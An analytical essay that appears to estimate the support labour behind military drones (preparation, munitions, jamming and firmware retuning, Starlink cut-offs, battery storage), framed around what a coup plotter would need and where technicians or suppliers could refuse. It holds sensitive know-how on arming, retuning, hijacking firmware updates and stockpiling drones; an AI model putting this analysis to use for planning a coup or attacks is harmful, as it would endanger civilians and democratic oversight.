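Ukraine set aside around 30 billion euros to buy 9 million drones in 2026, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. That is 750,000 a month. At half an hour each, preparing them would take 375,000 hours a month, the full-time work of about 2,200 people. This is compatible with the earlier estimate of 1,000 to 6,000 workshop technicians. Even in the largest drone war so far, then, preparing new drones would occupy only a small part of the 80,000 people who take part in Ukraine's drone operations.

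Russia used 8,836 kamikaze drones in 24 hours at the start of December and more than 10,000 on one day in October, according to Katola (2026) in *Russia uses 8,836 kamikaze drones against Ukraine in 24 hours*. At the December rate, Russia would need about 265,000 replacement drones a month.

Ukraine also publishes a different measure, the number of Russian drones it destroys. Its defence ministry counted more than 260,000 between the start of 2026 and 11 August, about 195,000 of them fixed-wing and 66,000 multirotor, according to the UK Defence Journal (2026). The General Staff's separate tally had reached 461,484 since February 2022, with 1,835 added for 14 August. The journal warns against treating the two counts as equivalent, although the ministry's July figures average a similar 1,950 a day.

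The ministry's count covers only drones that Ukrainian forces brought down. In July it included 19,945 multirotors. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* puts Russian FPV launches at 10,000 a day, or 310,000 over 31 days. Even if every multirotor in the count was an FPV, Ukraine brought down only about 6 percent of those launched. Russia also had to replace nearly all the others, because they exploded on a target or crashed by themselves.

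### Long-range drones against defended targets

Long-range attack drones fly hundreds of kilometres to hit refineries, factories and power stations. RUSI's *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* (2025), which draws on interviews with Ukrainian officers, found that when Ukraine sends 100 to 150 of them at a well-defended target, about ten reach it. Each drone costs between $20,000 and $80,000, and the damage is often slight. Across all of Ukraine's long-range strikes, fewer than 10 percent of munitions reached a target. The pictures of burning refineries were mostly taken at sites Russia had left undefended.

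Russia's long-range drones get through somewhat more often. In December 2025 Russia launched 5,131 one-way drones of the Iranian-designed Shahed type, and the Institute for Science and International Security counted 886 hits, or 17 percent. By May 2026, Molloy reports, Ukraine was intercepting 92 percent. In November Ukraine brought down 82 percent of 6,421 drones (Owl Insight, 2026, *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*). Nearly 44 percent of November's drones had jet engines, and Ukraine's commander-in-chief puts the interception rate for those at 80 percent (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

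None of these drones comes back, so each launch uses up one drone however good the air defences are. Better defences increase the number of launches needed for each hit. An attacker has to buy, move, fuel and arm six drones per hit if one in six gets through, and fifteen if one in fifteen does.

### Why FPV drones fail

The most useful evidence on FPV drones comes from records Jajcay kept during his six months on a Ukrainian team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. He counted a sortie as a success only if the drone found the right target, hit it and exploded.

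| What happened | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought the drone down | 31% |
| Hit the target, but the warhead failed | about 10% |
| Ukrainian jamming, without warning to the team | about 3% |
| Interference from another drone | at least 3% |
| Everything else | about 10% |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the others. It presumably covers batteries that died in flight, missed targets, and collisions with trees and power lines. Jajcay describes all of these but gives no numbers for them.

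Jamming by either side caused about 60 percent of failures. It also stopped many flights from starting. When Jajcay included missions his team declined because of weather, technical faults or jamming, the success rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent, which means the team turned down between 30 and 53 percent of the missions requested. Declined missions reduce what the force achieves, but they use up no drones and so don't add to the workshop's load.

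One team's records can't represent a front more than 1,200 kilometres long. OSW estimates that jamming neutralised a much higher share, up to 75 percent of all drones used by both sides in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the 70 percent accuracy that OSW reports for Ukrainian drones that year, unless accuracy refers only to drones that still had a signal when they reached the target. OSW also estimates that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes fail to destroy their targets. That is easier to reconcile with Jajcay's 43 percent, since a hit often leaves the target usable. Watling found that a suitably modified armoured vehicle can take 10 to 15 FPV hits and still be repairable.

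By Jajcay's figures, one successful hit takes 2.3 sorties. Because a quarter of the drones never take off, each hit takes about three delivered drones, unless technicians can fix the faulty ones.

### Cables and target tracking

Both armies have responded to jamming with drones that trail a hair-thin glass fibre from a spool. The fibre carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam. These drones can also fly down stairwells and into basements, where a radio-controlled drone loses contact. Without jamming or interference, and with everything else the same, Jajcay's team would have succeeded in 43 of the remaining 63 sorties, or 68 percent.

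But many fibre-optic drones still fail to reach their targets. In Militarnyi's *Vyriy Founder Compares Accuracy of Ukrainian and Russian Fiber Optic Drones*, Oleksii Babenko, founder of the drone maker Vyriy, estimated that only 10 to 30 percent of Ukrainian fibre-optic drones reach targets up to 15 kilometres away. With 10-kilometre spools, up to 50 percent do. He put the Russian rate at 80 percent, based on radio intercepts. If these estimates are roughly right, how well people make and fly the drones matters as much as their immunity to jamming.

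DroneXL (2026) reports that the fibre regularly snaps on long flights, and the crew then loses the drone. An engineer in one Ukrainian platoon added a back-up radio link for about $60 so that the pilot can keep flying if the fibre breaks. Trees can snag the fibre, and a drone that circles or doubles back can tangle it. A Ukrainian drone commander told TWZ that unskilled pilots lose a lot of fibre-optic drones.

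The fibre also gives the support crew more to carry and check. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reports that a spool weighs over a kilogram. A thousand sorties a day would therefore take more than a tonne of spools, compared with 870 kilograms of batteries. Most Ukrainian manufacturers wind the fibre on homemade machines. One kink or overtight turn ruins a spool, and a momentary power cut can spoil a batch. At first, spools, drones and control stations arrived separately, and soldiers glued and soldered them together. Many of these drones crashed for no obvious reason. Manufacturers now deliver complete sets, but their control stations often don't work with other makers' drones, so a unit may need several stations.

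Poor-quality drones also mean more supply trips. One crew commander told Ukrainska Pravda that his vehicle had made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out defective. His men then had to haul them out and return with working ones.

About 90 percent of the fibre on the market comes from China, according to OSW. Chinese shipments to Russia grew from 119,000 miles in May 2025 to 328,000 that August, Euromaidan Press reports, while Ukraine received 72 miles in August. At 20 kilometres per drone, Russia's August shipment would equip about 26,000 drones, enough for less than three days at 10,000 launches a day. Yet fibre-optic models make up 60 percent of Russian FPVs in some key sectors. Either imports have multiplied since then, Russia also gets a lot of fibre in ready-wound spools that the shipment figure doesn't include, or these drones are much rarer in other sectors.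 Fibre-optic models made up no more than 15 percent of Ukrainian drones along the front in January 2026.

A plotter who expected jamming would have to stock up on spools in advance, since every flight uses one.

Onboard target tracking, or "pixel lock", is lighter. The pilot marks a target in the video, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres even if the signal fails. Many pilots lose contact at this stage because hills and buildings block the radio link when a drone flies low. Tracking can't help a drone that loses its signal several kilometres out. OSW reports that the technique needs better cameras and processors and a lot of testing, and the software can't yet reliably aim for a tank's weak spot. One commander told Watling that his pilots "would never use pixel lock if they can maintain the video feed", because it makes their drones much less effective against most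 targets. Watling found it more useful against things with a regular outline, such as antennas and air-defence systems.

### The explosive charges

Every armed sortie uses munitions, whether or not the drone returns. In the example above, cutting losses from 80 to 5 percent saves 375 hours of preparing drones but does not reduce the work on explosives. The charge on an FPV drone weighs up to 1.5 kilograms, according to Jajcay, so 1,000 sorties a day can use 1.5 tonnes. A Vampire, one of Ukraine's heavy bomber drones, carries up to 15 kilograms, so 1,000 full loads would weigh 15 tonnes.

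Depot staff store and issue drone munitions, drivers bring them forward, and workshop specialists adapt some of them before the technician at the launch position fits them. Jajcay says reusable drones usually drop modified mortar shells or small grenades, which cost less than $100 each.

The work needs trained people mainly because mistakes can kill the crew. The technician also has to deal with defective munitions and with bombers that return still loaded. He needs to know which munition suits which target, since a charge meant for soldiers in the open may do nothing to a roofed dugout.

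Munitions workers are harder to replace than battery workers. An army has other people who know explosives, including combat engineers and bomb-disposal teams, but a coup plotter can't have a clerk arming drones the same day. In peacetime he may also have to get munitions out of a guarded depot, where someone can ask what they are for. If the munitions workers refused to help, his drones could still watch a city and frighten people, but they couldn't bomb anyone unless they were already armed.

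### Crowds, shotguns and the rest of the army

A force watching a capital with reusable drones might lose very few of them, because protesters don't usually have jammers. At 200 sorties a day and losses of 5 percent, it would need 10 replacements a day. Preparing them would take five hours, which one technician could manage. If the same 200 sorties were FPV strikes against soldiers who fought back, nearly every drone would need replacing. Preparation would then take about 100 hours a day, enough work for 12 or 13 people, which is still few enough for a plotter to recruit.

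A plotter would still lose some drones in a city. Jajcay's colleagues flew drones into power lines, and buildings cut their radio links. As many as a dozen teams shared a few frequencies, so a crew sometimes waited half an hour for a free one. A plotter who concentrated his drones over a few government buildings could face the same congestion. Civilians could also shoot at the drones, and shotguns are common in some countries. Soldiers told Molloy that a shotgun can bring down a small drone, though an assault rifle almost never will at 300 metres.

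Even a low loss rate per sortie can mean high daily losses, because a reusable drone can fly many sorties a day. A drone that makes six flights a day with a 5 percent risk of loss on each has a 26 percent chance of being lost that day. The plotters' stockpile of 1,000 machines lasted 31 days at losses of 5 percent a day. It would last about five days if every machine flew six times a day with a 5 percent risk on each flight.

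Army units that opposed the coup would be far more dangerous to the drones than a crowd. Watling reports that soldiers can easily shield their positions from FPV drones, that jamming can stop radio-controlled ones from operating in an area, and that an enemy can find and strike the pilots, including those who control their drones by fibre-optic cable. Ukraine says it struck nearly 10,000 positions of Russian drone operators in May 2026 (ArmyInform, *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia*, 2026). Because loyal units belong to the same army as the plotter, they might already know which frequencies his drones use and where his crews are based, while a foreign enemy would have to find this out.

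They might not act at once, though. In the first days of the 2022 invasion, Russian air defenders had orders to treat every aircraft as friendly, and Ukrainian drones and aircraft struck Russian columns. *Disrupting Russian Air Defence Production* reports that Ukrainian aircraft losses rose immediately once the defenders turned to protecting key sites. A coup would begin with the same confusion, because the drones would carry the army's own markings and other units would not know whether they were on an authorised exercise. Loss rates from the fourth year of a war are a poor guide to losses on the first evening of a coup, but they could be a better guide by the second or third day if other units decided to resist.

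The figure of ten arrivals from 100 to 150 launches applies least well to a coup, because it describes drones that cross a long stretch of defended territory. A plotter with a garrison in the capital could launch his from a few streets away. Wartime experience with jammers may apply better. Jajcay writes that Ukrainian infantry with portable jammers switched them on whenever they heard a drone, without waiting to find out whose it was. Soldiers in a capital who had not yet chosen a side might do the same to protect themselves. If their units had jammers and the plotter's drones were controlled by radio, they would bring the drones down without having to agree with one another about the coup.

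## Firmware, radio frequencies and the suppliers of software

Jamming caused most of the failures on Jajcay's team. Technicians have to find out which radio frequencies the enemy is blocking and move the drones to others. Some of this work requires soldering, but the rest can be done on a computer, and the person doing it may work for a company on another continent.

### Jamming, diagnosis and retuning

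According to Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones*, a jammer broadcasts a stronger signal on the frequency that carries the pilot's commands, and the drone then crashes or, if it has the necessary software, flies home. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen reports from a Ukrainian workshop in January 2026 that Russian jammers mainly target the video signal instead, so the pilot sees only static.

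In 2023 FPV drones used two main bands for control. Jammers soon covered both, and drone makers moved to others. Molloy found that by 2025 the control signals could be anywhere between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz, and Ukraine didn't have enough jammers to cover the whole range.

Istek, who leads electronic warfare in the Khartiia Brigade, told Ukrainska Pravda that a Russian drone his unit couldn't jam had hit them. His technicians examined its radio chip and found that it could work on a much wider range of frequencies than Russian pilots were then using. The Russians could switch to the other frequencies by updating the firmware, so Istek ordered a batch of jammers for them in advance. When the new jammers arrive, Russian technicians have to work out why their drones are failing, look for a gap in the jamming, and change the firmware again.

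Firmware can retune a radio only within the limits of its hardware. To use frequencies outside those limits, someone has to fit a new radio or antenna, if the unit has any. Captain Ihor Shuty, who commands a Ukrainian jamming company, says in Fragments' *The “Waiters” Are Everywhere, Trench Electronic Warfare and Mortars Are Dying Out* that Russian units are moving to unusual bands but still fly many older drones because they lack the equipment.

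Jamming takes people too. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's secret weapon against Russia's drone swarms*, a soldier who looks after a jammer called Damba says the post needs at least two people. In bunkers nearby, one colleague watches the intercepted video, another tracks the drone's position and a third switches on the jamming. They leave certain frequencies clear because Ukrainian pilots have asked them to. In a coup, crews like these could bring down a plotter's drones by jamming the frequencies they normally leave clear.

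Soldiers need to know how to jam drones. Oleksii Dubynka of the Come Back Alive Foundation, a Ukrainian charity, told Ukrainska Pravda that soldiers misuse most jamming equipment or bring down their own side's drones with it. Kvertus, a Ukrainian manufacturer, wants to connect thousands of jammers in a network that one operator could control. That would require fewer trained people, but it would let one person decide whose drones could fly along much of the front.

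The length of a cycle depends on what has to change. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the support group Dignitas Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that frequencies can change within a single day. Rivero likewise found that soldiers in battalion workshops needed hours to retune drones. One of Molloy's interviewees said the wider contest between drones and counter-drone systems changes weekly. Major modifications to long-range drones take four to six weeks. Molloy also reports that Ukraine copied Russia's fibre-optic control within a week, but one of her interviewees said his company had built a fibre-optic drone in 2022 and found the cable too expensive.

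A coup that succeeded in two days would be over before most of these cycles finished. The plotter would need people to retune his drones only if someone jammed them. Loyal units that already knew his frequencies might start jamming within hours, in which case he would need those people the same day.

### Writing the code and loading it

The technicians Schwennesen met write their own firmware by adapting software that hobbyists developed for civilian drones. Their version shows the pilot when someone is jamming the drone and can switch channels automatically, so it already does some of the work a technician would otherwise do between flights.

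AI can do more of the software work. The Russian freelancers used Claude Code to build swarm software that once needed a larger team of programmers. Much of the remaining work is physical. Someone has to recover an enemy drone and open it up, replace radios and antennas, connect each drone to a computer to load the new software, and test-fly a few drones before trusting it.

Suppose a programmer needs 40 hours to write and test a change, and a technician needs five minutes to load it onto each of 1,000 drones. Both figures are guesses, but together they make about 123 hours of work. If AI cuts the programming to one hour, the job still takes about 84 hours, or about a third less. The AI doesn't replace any of the technicians, who are most of the people in this example.

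Sending updates by radio or over the internet would remove most of the other 83 hours, along with the technicians' chance to refuse. Workshop staff who load firmware by cable can decline, delay, or keep the old version, but if the update arrives remotely, they may not know that anything has changed.

### Who can change every drone at once

Locally written firmware is hard for anyone outside the unit to withdraw. The civilian software behind the Ukrainian versions is freely available, so no company can cancel it, and a coup plotter with one good programmer could maintain a copy. But when many workshops use different versions, nobody can alter all the drones from one place. Standardizing the software would save labour and make such central changes possible.

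Russia has a more centralized system for some of its drones. A firmware called 1001 adapts Chinese-made DJI drones for military use, and workshops load it through terminals connected to the developers' servers. In July 2025 the developers said that hackers had broken into the servers and put terminals out of action. Little is public about how many workshops lost access or for how long. Drones that already had the firmware could fly without the servers, so the attack would have hindered the preparation of new drones more than it affected those at the front.

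The attack could have been worse if the hackers had left the terminals working and replaced the firmware with an altered version. Technicians might have installed it on each drone by hand without noticing, because manual installation protects against a hostile update only if the technician can recognize one.

### SpaceX cuts off Russian terminals

The best-documented case of a supplier stopping an army's drones involves Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. SpaceX never officially sold it in Russia, but Russian troops obtained terminals through third countries and registered them to front men, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The troops used the terminals for internet access at the front and to send drone video to headquarters. Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) describes how commanders watched the video and directed individual soldiers by radio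 or text message.

In late 2025 Russian units began mounting Starlink terminals on drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, has an average range of about 30 kilometres. A Starlink terminal let pilots steer one into moving trucks up to 100 kilometres behind the front and made jamming much less effective.

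Ukraine had hesitated to ask for a cut-off because its own troops had far more unregistered terminals than the Russians did. In February 2024 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, warned that shutting off the service near the front would be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's drones, according to Meduza. Two years later, as defence minister, he persuaded Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, to do it, the Kyiv Independent reports. SpaceX imposed the first restrictions by 1 February 2026. The next day the Ukrainian government ordered that only registered terminals should work. Users had to register through DELTA, a military platform, or Diia, the government's public services app, according to Kolomychenko (2026). Fedorov announced that by 5 February the first batch of registered terminals was working and Russian ones were not.

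A company and a government disconnected an army's terminals within about a week, without persuading any Russian technician to help. A Ukrainian brigade in the Zaporizhzhia area reported fewer Russian assaults and FPV flights afterwards. *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* (Naber, 2026) quotes a Russian soldier, whose radio conversation a Ukrainian unit intercepted, as saying that his side had only "radios, cables and pigeons" left. Much of this evidence comes from Ukrainians, who had reason to advertise a success. The institute also saw a sign of trouble in Rubicon's decision to stop publishing the locations of its strikes, but Rubicon could have had other reasons for secrecy. Russian military bloggers had no wish to encourage Ukraine, so their complaints are better evidence. One pro-war channel, quoted by CEPA, admitted that Starlink had been the "easy route" compared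 with building a Russian system.

Russian drones with ordinary radio control, fibre-optic cables or autonomous guidance still flew after the cut-off, analysts told RFE/RL. Long-range Shahed drones could relay signals to one another, which let pilots control some of them without a satellite. Colonel Vladyslav Voloshyn, a spokesman for Ukraine's southern forces, reported fewer FPV strikes in the Zaporizhzhia area but more glide bombs.

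Starlink had saved Russian soldiers a good deal of support work, which they had to do themselves when they replaced it. Some units tried terminals from Gazprom Space Systems, but according to Euromaidan Press' *“It's ass”: Ukraine's intelligence intercepts Russian troops struggling with Gazprom terminals*, these depended on only five satellites, which were mostly busy with civilian customers. Others used chains of modems and relay stations about two kilometres apart. A 30-kilometre link with that spacing needs about 15 stations, and someone has to install, power and repair each one. The Insider expected troops to lay cables and old-fashioned telephone lines as well.

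Russia also tried to get back onto the network. Ukrainian officials said that Russians were offering Ukrainians bribes to register terminals for them, and the Atlantic Council reports warnings that they were pressuring the families of prisoners of war. The Institute for the Study of War expected Russia to need at least six months to recover some of what it had lost. Kyiv Independent's *Don't believe in fairy tales* reported that Russia had built but not yet launched 16 satellites for Rassvet, its planned equivalent of Starlink. In May, Brovdi still considered Rassvet much inferior, though he expected it to restore some of what Starlink had provided.

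### The speed cap on Ukraine's drones

Eight months later, on the night of 14 October 2026, Ukraine's own drones began losing their connections. As part of the action against Russia, SpaceX had made ordinary terminals disconnect when they moved too fast, which stopped people from using them on drones. Ukraine's military accounts were exempt because they ran on Starshield, the version of Starlink for governments and armed forces, but that night the exemption stopped working.

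Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that drones lost their Starlink connection at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometres per hour, depending on the unit and the machine, and that the threshold rose to 160 the next day. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports instead that the threshold started at 160, fell to between 60 and 80, and then rose. The speed limits made several operations fail. Cook's *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026) reports that a limit of 160 kilometres per hour held some of Ukraine's most-used drones to half their previous speed, including interceptors that chase Russia's jet-powered attack drones.

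*The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026) reports that the first cap lasted ten days and that another was in force by 12 November. In *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026), two military sources said that by late November the limits applied only over Russian-occupied land. One of them said that some strike missions had suffered extremely high losses and that commanders had cancelled others.

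It is still unclear who ordered the limits on Starshield in Ukraine. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reports that two US officials and a Western official told Reuters the order came from inside the White House. At the time, President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. A senior US official replied that the president had made no such request. Musk wrote that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so the military or the president decides on any limits. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said Washington had given no order and the provider could make such decisions under its terms of service, according to h.ua's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield порушило роботу українських дронів та зв'язку на фронті* (2026). In November SpaceX told Ukraine that there were no restrictions and blamed a technical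 problem. *Starshield speed limits return in Ukraine* (Bellini, 2026) reports that US senators were by then demanding to know who had given the order.

A technical fault could explain the first night, but it is hard to believe that a fault would disconnect drones only over occupied land and return after a repair. Kirill Lyukov, a drone specialist at a Ukrainian charity, didn't rule out a fault. He also noted that the limits could not affect the refinery strikes, because Ukraine's terminals don't work over Russia. Germany, which pays for the service according to Militarnyi, did not control it.

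### When other companies refuse

Technology companies have also limited what military customers can do with cloud computing and AI. In September 2025 Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The newspaper later reported that the unit had moved the data elsewhere before Microsoft acted, so it apparently kept the recordings.

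Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 bears more directly on coups. The company refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In response, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The same day, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which it said also ruled out mass domestic surveillance. A government with several suppliers can replace one that refuses, unless they all insist on the same limits.

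A supplier's refusal also works better when it provides a service than when it has already delivered a finished product. A drone that relies on a satellite link or a company's cloud can stop working the day the company cuts off access. Once a programmer has used an AI model to write flight software, the software runs without the AI company's permission.

### Could a supplier stop a coup?

A foreign supplier can refuse a coup plotter more safely and easily than the crew of a drone base can. A plotter in a small country can't use his machines to coerce SpaceX, whose offices are in the United States, and the company's managers could refuse him without coordinating with dozens of crews.

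Suppliers would first have to know which users to cut off. Ukraine's register of Starlink terminals works because it separates Ukrainian terminals from Russian ones. Army units that joined a coup would already be on the register, alongside the units that opposed them. Someone would have to tell SpaceX which terminals belonged to the plotters, while the plotters claimed to speak for the government. Cutting off the whole capital would be quicker, but it would also disconnect the people trying to resist.

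A plotter may not need the supplier. Fedorov's warning and the Russian losses both involved a long front. Pilots covering only a few streets could fly small drones by ordinary radio, using firmware from their own workshop. Ground robots could be more vulnerable to being cut off, since Ukraine controls them mostly through Starlink, according to Shuty.

The plotter could also use the mobile phone network. Molloy reports that some drones carry Ukrainian SIM cards, and the Institute for the Study of War cites Russian sources who said that Russia had used them to attack Zaporizhzhia. If so, Ukrainian phone companies carried the attacking drones' signals, presumably without knowing it. A phone company that found out could shut down its masts, but telecommunications are on Luttwak's list of the first things plotters seize.

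A coup plotter may also hold the supplier's power to restrict service. By Musk's account, the US military or the president makes that decision for Starshield. Davidson gives the example of a president who gradually removes the limits on his own power. Such a president could slow or disconnect units that opposed him without asking their crews, and perhaps without admitting it. The source of a restriction can be hard to identify, as Ukraine found when it spent weeks trying to learn who had restricted its drones.

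Someone who controls a satellite link can stop drones, but that alone doesn't let him fly them. Control of firmware updates could let him do both. Suppose 40 workshops each maintain their own software, and the army replaces them with a central team of ten people who send updates remotely. The team could then ground the whole fleet by refusing to help a coup plotter or by sending an update that disables the drones. But if the plotter recruits the team or hacks its server, he could lock out crews who oppose him or make the drones obey a different commander. Before the change, he would have had to win over or deceive the workshops one at a time.

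An army could keep some of that protection by requiring each workshop to approve an update before its drones install it. The technicians could check that the file matches one that a second, independent team has examined, and refuse it if it does not, without having to read all the code themselves.

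## How long stored drones, robots and batteries stay ready

A plotter who expects technicians to refuse on the day of a coup can have them do their work months earlier and store the machines. Whether this works depends on readiness, the share of machines that would work as intended if used today. Readiness falls because batteries, seals and solder joints deteriorate, and because opponents find ways to defeat even machines in perfect condition.

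### What storage does to a battery

A lithium-ion cell loses capacity even when unused, because slow chemical reactions use up some of the lithium that carries its charge. Engineers call this calendar ageing. Lam, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of insights*, followed 232 commercial cells of eight types for up to 13 years, at temperatures from 24 to 85°C and either half or fully charged. At 24°C and half charge, one type of Panasonic cell took 231 weeks (about 4.4 years) to lose 10 percent of its capacity. That loss would shorten a ten-minute drone flight by about one minute.

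Heat and a full charge both speed up the loss. *Analysis of Lithium-ion Battery Cells Degradation Based on Different Manufacturers* (2020) reports that after 30 months at 35°C, fully charged Sony cells had lost 8 percent, while those at a fifth of their charge had lost less than 3 percent. Cells at 70 percent charge lost 5.3 percent at 35°C and 0.3 percent at 10°C. These were lithium iron phosphate cells, a different chemistry from the Kiborg drone pack's, but *Characterization, ageing and post-mortem dataset of commercial 58Ah prismatic NMC cells* (2026) reports the same pattern in a chemistry closer to that pack's.

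A coup plotter would want to store batteries fully charged. In *Onboard Health Estimation using Distribution of Relaxation Times for Lithium-ion Batteries* (2024), researchers stored cells rated at 5 amp-hours for 90 days at 80 or 100 percent charge, some of them at 40°C. All of them still held at least 5.2 amp-hours, more than their rating. A full cell does much worse in a computer simulation in *Linking Calendar and Cycle Ageing in Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2026), losing a fifth of its capacity within five months at 25°C and in a little over two months at 40°C. The simulated cell may be a worse one, but the measurements deserve more weight for the first three months because forecasts of ageing can be badly wrong. When Lam and colleagues used their hotter tests to predict the life of the Panasonic cell at 24°C, they got 128 weeks instead of 231.

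Some cells also do worse than the averages. Lam and colleagues found that cells of the same type, stored in the same conditions, aged at noticeably different rates. If one cell in a hundred goes bad, about 11 percent of 12-cell packs will contain at least one bad cell. The cells' electrical resistance also rose, but the rise did not closely match their loss of capacity. A pack with high resistance can therefore pass a capacity test and still fail to deliver enough power for take-off.

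Batteries also lose charge in storage, typically a few percent a month. At 3 percent a month, a full pack would still be about 83 percent charged after six months, and recharging would restore the rest. A pack is at greater risk if it is stored nearly empty or has a charge indicator that constantly draws a little current, because its cells can fall below their safe minimum voltage.

A plotter can store his battery packs half charged or full. Half-charged packs should last for years, but somebody has to charge them the night before the coup, which still takes ten hours of handling for 200 FPV drones. Full packs age faster, but probably need no one to charge them for the first few months.

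### Missiles that wait for twenty years

Rubber seals also harden, grease thickens and connectors corrode. Ground robots have more parts that can fail than FPV drones, which have few moving parts apart from their motors and propellers. Measurements of how cheap drones survive storage are scarce, so the best comparison is with missiles, which spend nearly all their service lives in storage.

Most munitions have a shelf life of 5 to 20 years, depending on the component, according to StrategyPage (2010). A factory-made charge should therefore outlast the radio of the drone that carries it. Many drone warheads are less reliable than factory-made charges because workshops adapt them from other munitions. Jajcay's team had frequent duds, though its warheads had not been stored for long.

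The Javelin anti-tank missile shows how designers can remove most of the work for the user. In *The Case for Treating Drones as Ammunition*, two US Special Forces officers, Griffiths and Ivas (2025), explain that the missile arrives in a protective crate and that the gunner unpacks it and inserts a single-use battery before firing. They want the US Army to store and issue small drones in weatherproof cases, with batteries handled like the Javelin's. A force with such drones would not need a charging crew, and it would lose little by making the batteries single-use, at least outside training, because an FPV strike destroys the battery anyway.

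Stored missiles still need some attention. A testing programme has raised their average shelf life from 7.9 to 22.6 years, according to the U.S. Army's *Army researchers extend missile system shelf life*. *Success Stories* reports that the programme tests about 5,000 missiles a year without damaging them and removes any that fail, improving reliability at each site by 2 to 7 percent. Laboratories also test more than 900 components a year, and the army fires some missiles because flights reveal faults that the other tests miss.

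### Working drones that nobody can use

Ukraine has warehouses of drones that fly well but can't get past Russian jamming. The state buys them in batches of 10,000 to 20,000, and the jamming has often changed by the time they arrive. TechRadar's *The second life of drones* reports that a frequency stayed usable for about six months in 2023 and now lasts three months or less. One of Molloy's interviewees also described drones getting new circuit boards, software and frequencies within a single year, along with a move from analogue to digital video, which is harder to intercept.

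In September 2025 the activist Serhii Sternenko said that more than half of the 2 million FPV drones the state had supplied were in warehouses, unfit for use, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Most government-ordered FPV drones are unusable or need overhaul, Sternenko says* (2025). He blamed delivery delays of one to six months but also complained of motors attached the wrong way, so his figure mixes outdated drones with badly made ones. He has a stake in the matter because his foundation raises money to refit drones.

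The foundation's workshop, described in Sternenko Community's *ReDrone*, adapts drones to the jamming and targets in a particular unit's sector, mostly by replacing their video transmitters. It refits up to 2,000 drones a month, and at that rate a million would take more than 40 years. If Sternenko is right about the number, either frontline units refit most of the drones themselves or many never fly.

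In Zaichyky's *About the drone workshop that helps to destroy the russians*, a volunteer workshop says that refitting a drone with a new control or video channel usually takes 30 minutes to an hour. A plotter with 200 outdated drones would therefore need 100 to 200 hours of skilled work and a supply of the right transmitters.

Before the workshop existed, when the Russians jammed a drone's frequencies, crews used military chat rooms to trade it to units in places where those frequencies still worked. A drone could be obsolete in one sector and useful in another on the same day, depending on which jammers were nearby. A drone's date of manufacture is therefore only a rough guide to whether it will still work.

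### Why governments hesitate to fill warehouses

*In the rush to buy drones, make sure not to stockpile obsolescence* (Breaking Defense, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from Colonel Dustin Thomas, whose command oversees US military contracts for uncrewed systems. If the Pentagon bought 100,000 drones at $1,000 each and the enemy found a countermeasure after the first 30,000, the other 70,000 would be useless, and each useful drone would have cost $3,333. Thomas would instead stockpile components and maintain flexible factories.

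Other officials make the same argument. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, called it pointless to stockpile drones worth billions of euros because the technology changes radically within two or three months, according to *Germany will not build up drone stockpiles for war with Russia*. In June 2026 the British minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that it doesn't always make sense to keep "a warehouse full of millions of drones", and that the ability to produce them matters more (*Oral Answers to Questions*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). He also mentioned shortages of motors, magnets and cameras, which would limit production.

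These governments still want some drones in stock. Pollard said in March that the British Army was reviewing long-term stockpile options for one-way attack drones, according to Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Air Systems* (2026). *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026) reports that German legislators cleared an initial 540 million euros for attack drones, with plans to buy tens of thousands. The German ministry wants an innovation clause, according to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026). An expert told DW that such clauses oblige manufacturers to keep updating what they have sold. The clauses make storage more practical, but the owner then depends on the manufacturer's technicians.

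American plans also include both replacing lost drones and stockpiling them. Defense-Aerospace's *U.S. Army Expands Drone Buying Plan* reports that the Army wants at least a million drones within two to three years, which officials describe as a standing capacity to replace losses. Defense One (2025) reported that US commanders in Europe were working to stockpile drones for NATO's eastern flank. The Kyiv School of Economics recommends a national drone reserve for the United States, mainly to give manufacturers steady orders.

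Taiwan has a stronger reason to hold stocks, because a Chinese blockade could cut the island off from suppliers. The Strategist's *How Taiwan must prepare to face Chinese drone saturation* therefore recommends storing interceptors, radar components and spare parts in advance. But Shu Hsiao-huang, a researcher at a state defence institute, told the Taipei Times (2026) that buying drones over several years would keep them up to date. The government has aimed for 200,000 military drones, though under a law passed in August 2026 the legislature must approve the money every year, according to Kessler's *Can Taiwan build drones*.

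Russia relies on new production for its Shahed-type drones, which hit Ukraine only 5 to 15 days after they leave the factory, according to the radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov in Euromaidan Press' *Production dates on downed Russian weapons* (2026). Iskander ballistic missiles that Russia launched in mid-2026 carried production dates from 2025. Russia may just be using Shaheds as fast as it can make them, so the short gap doesn't show that they keep badly.

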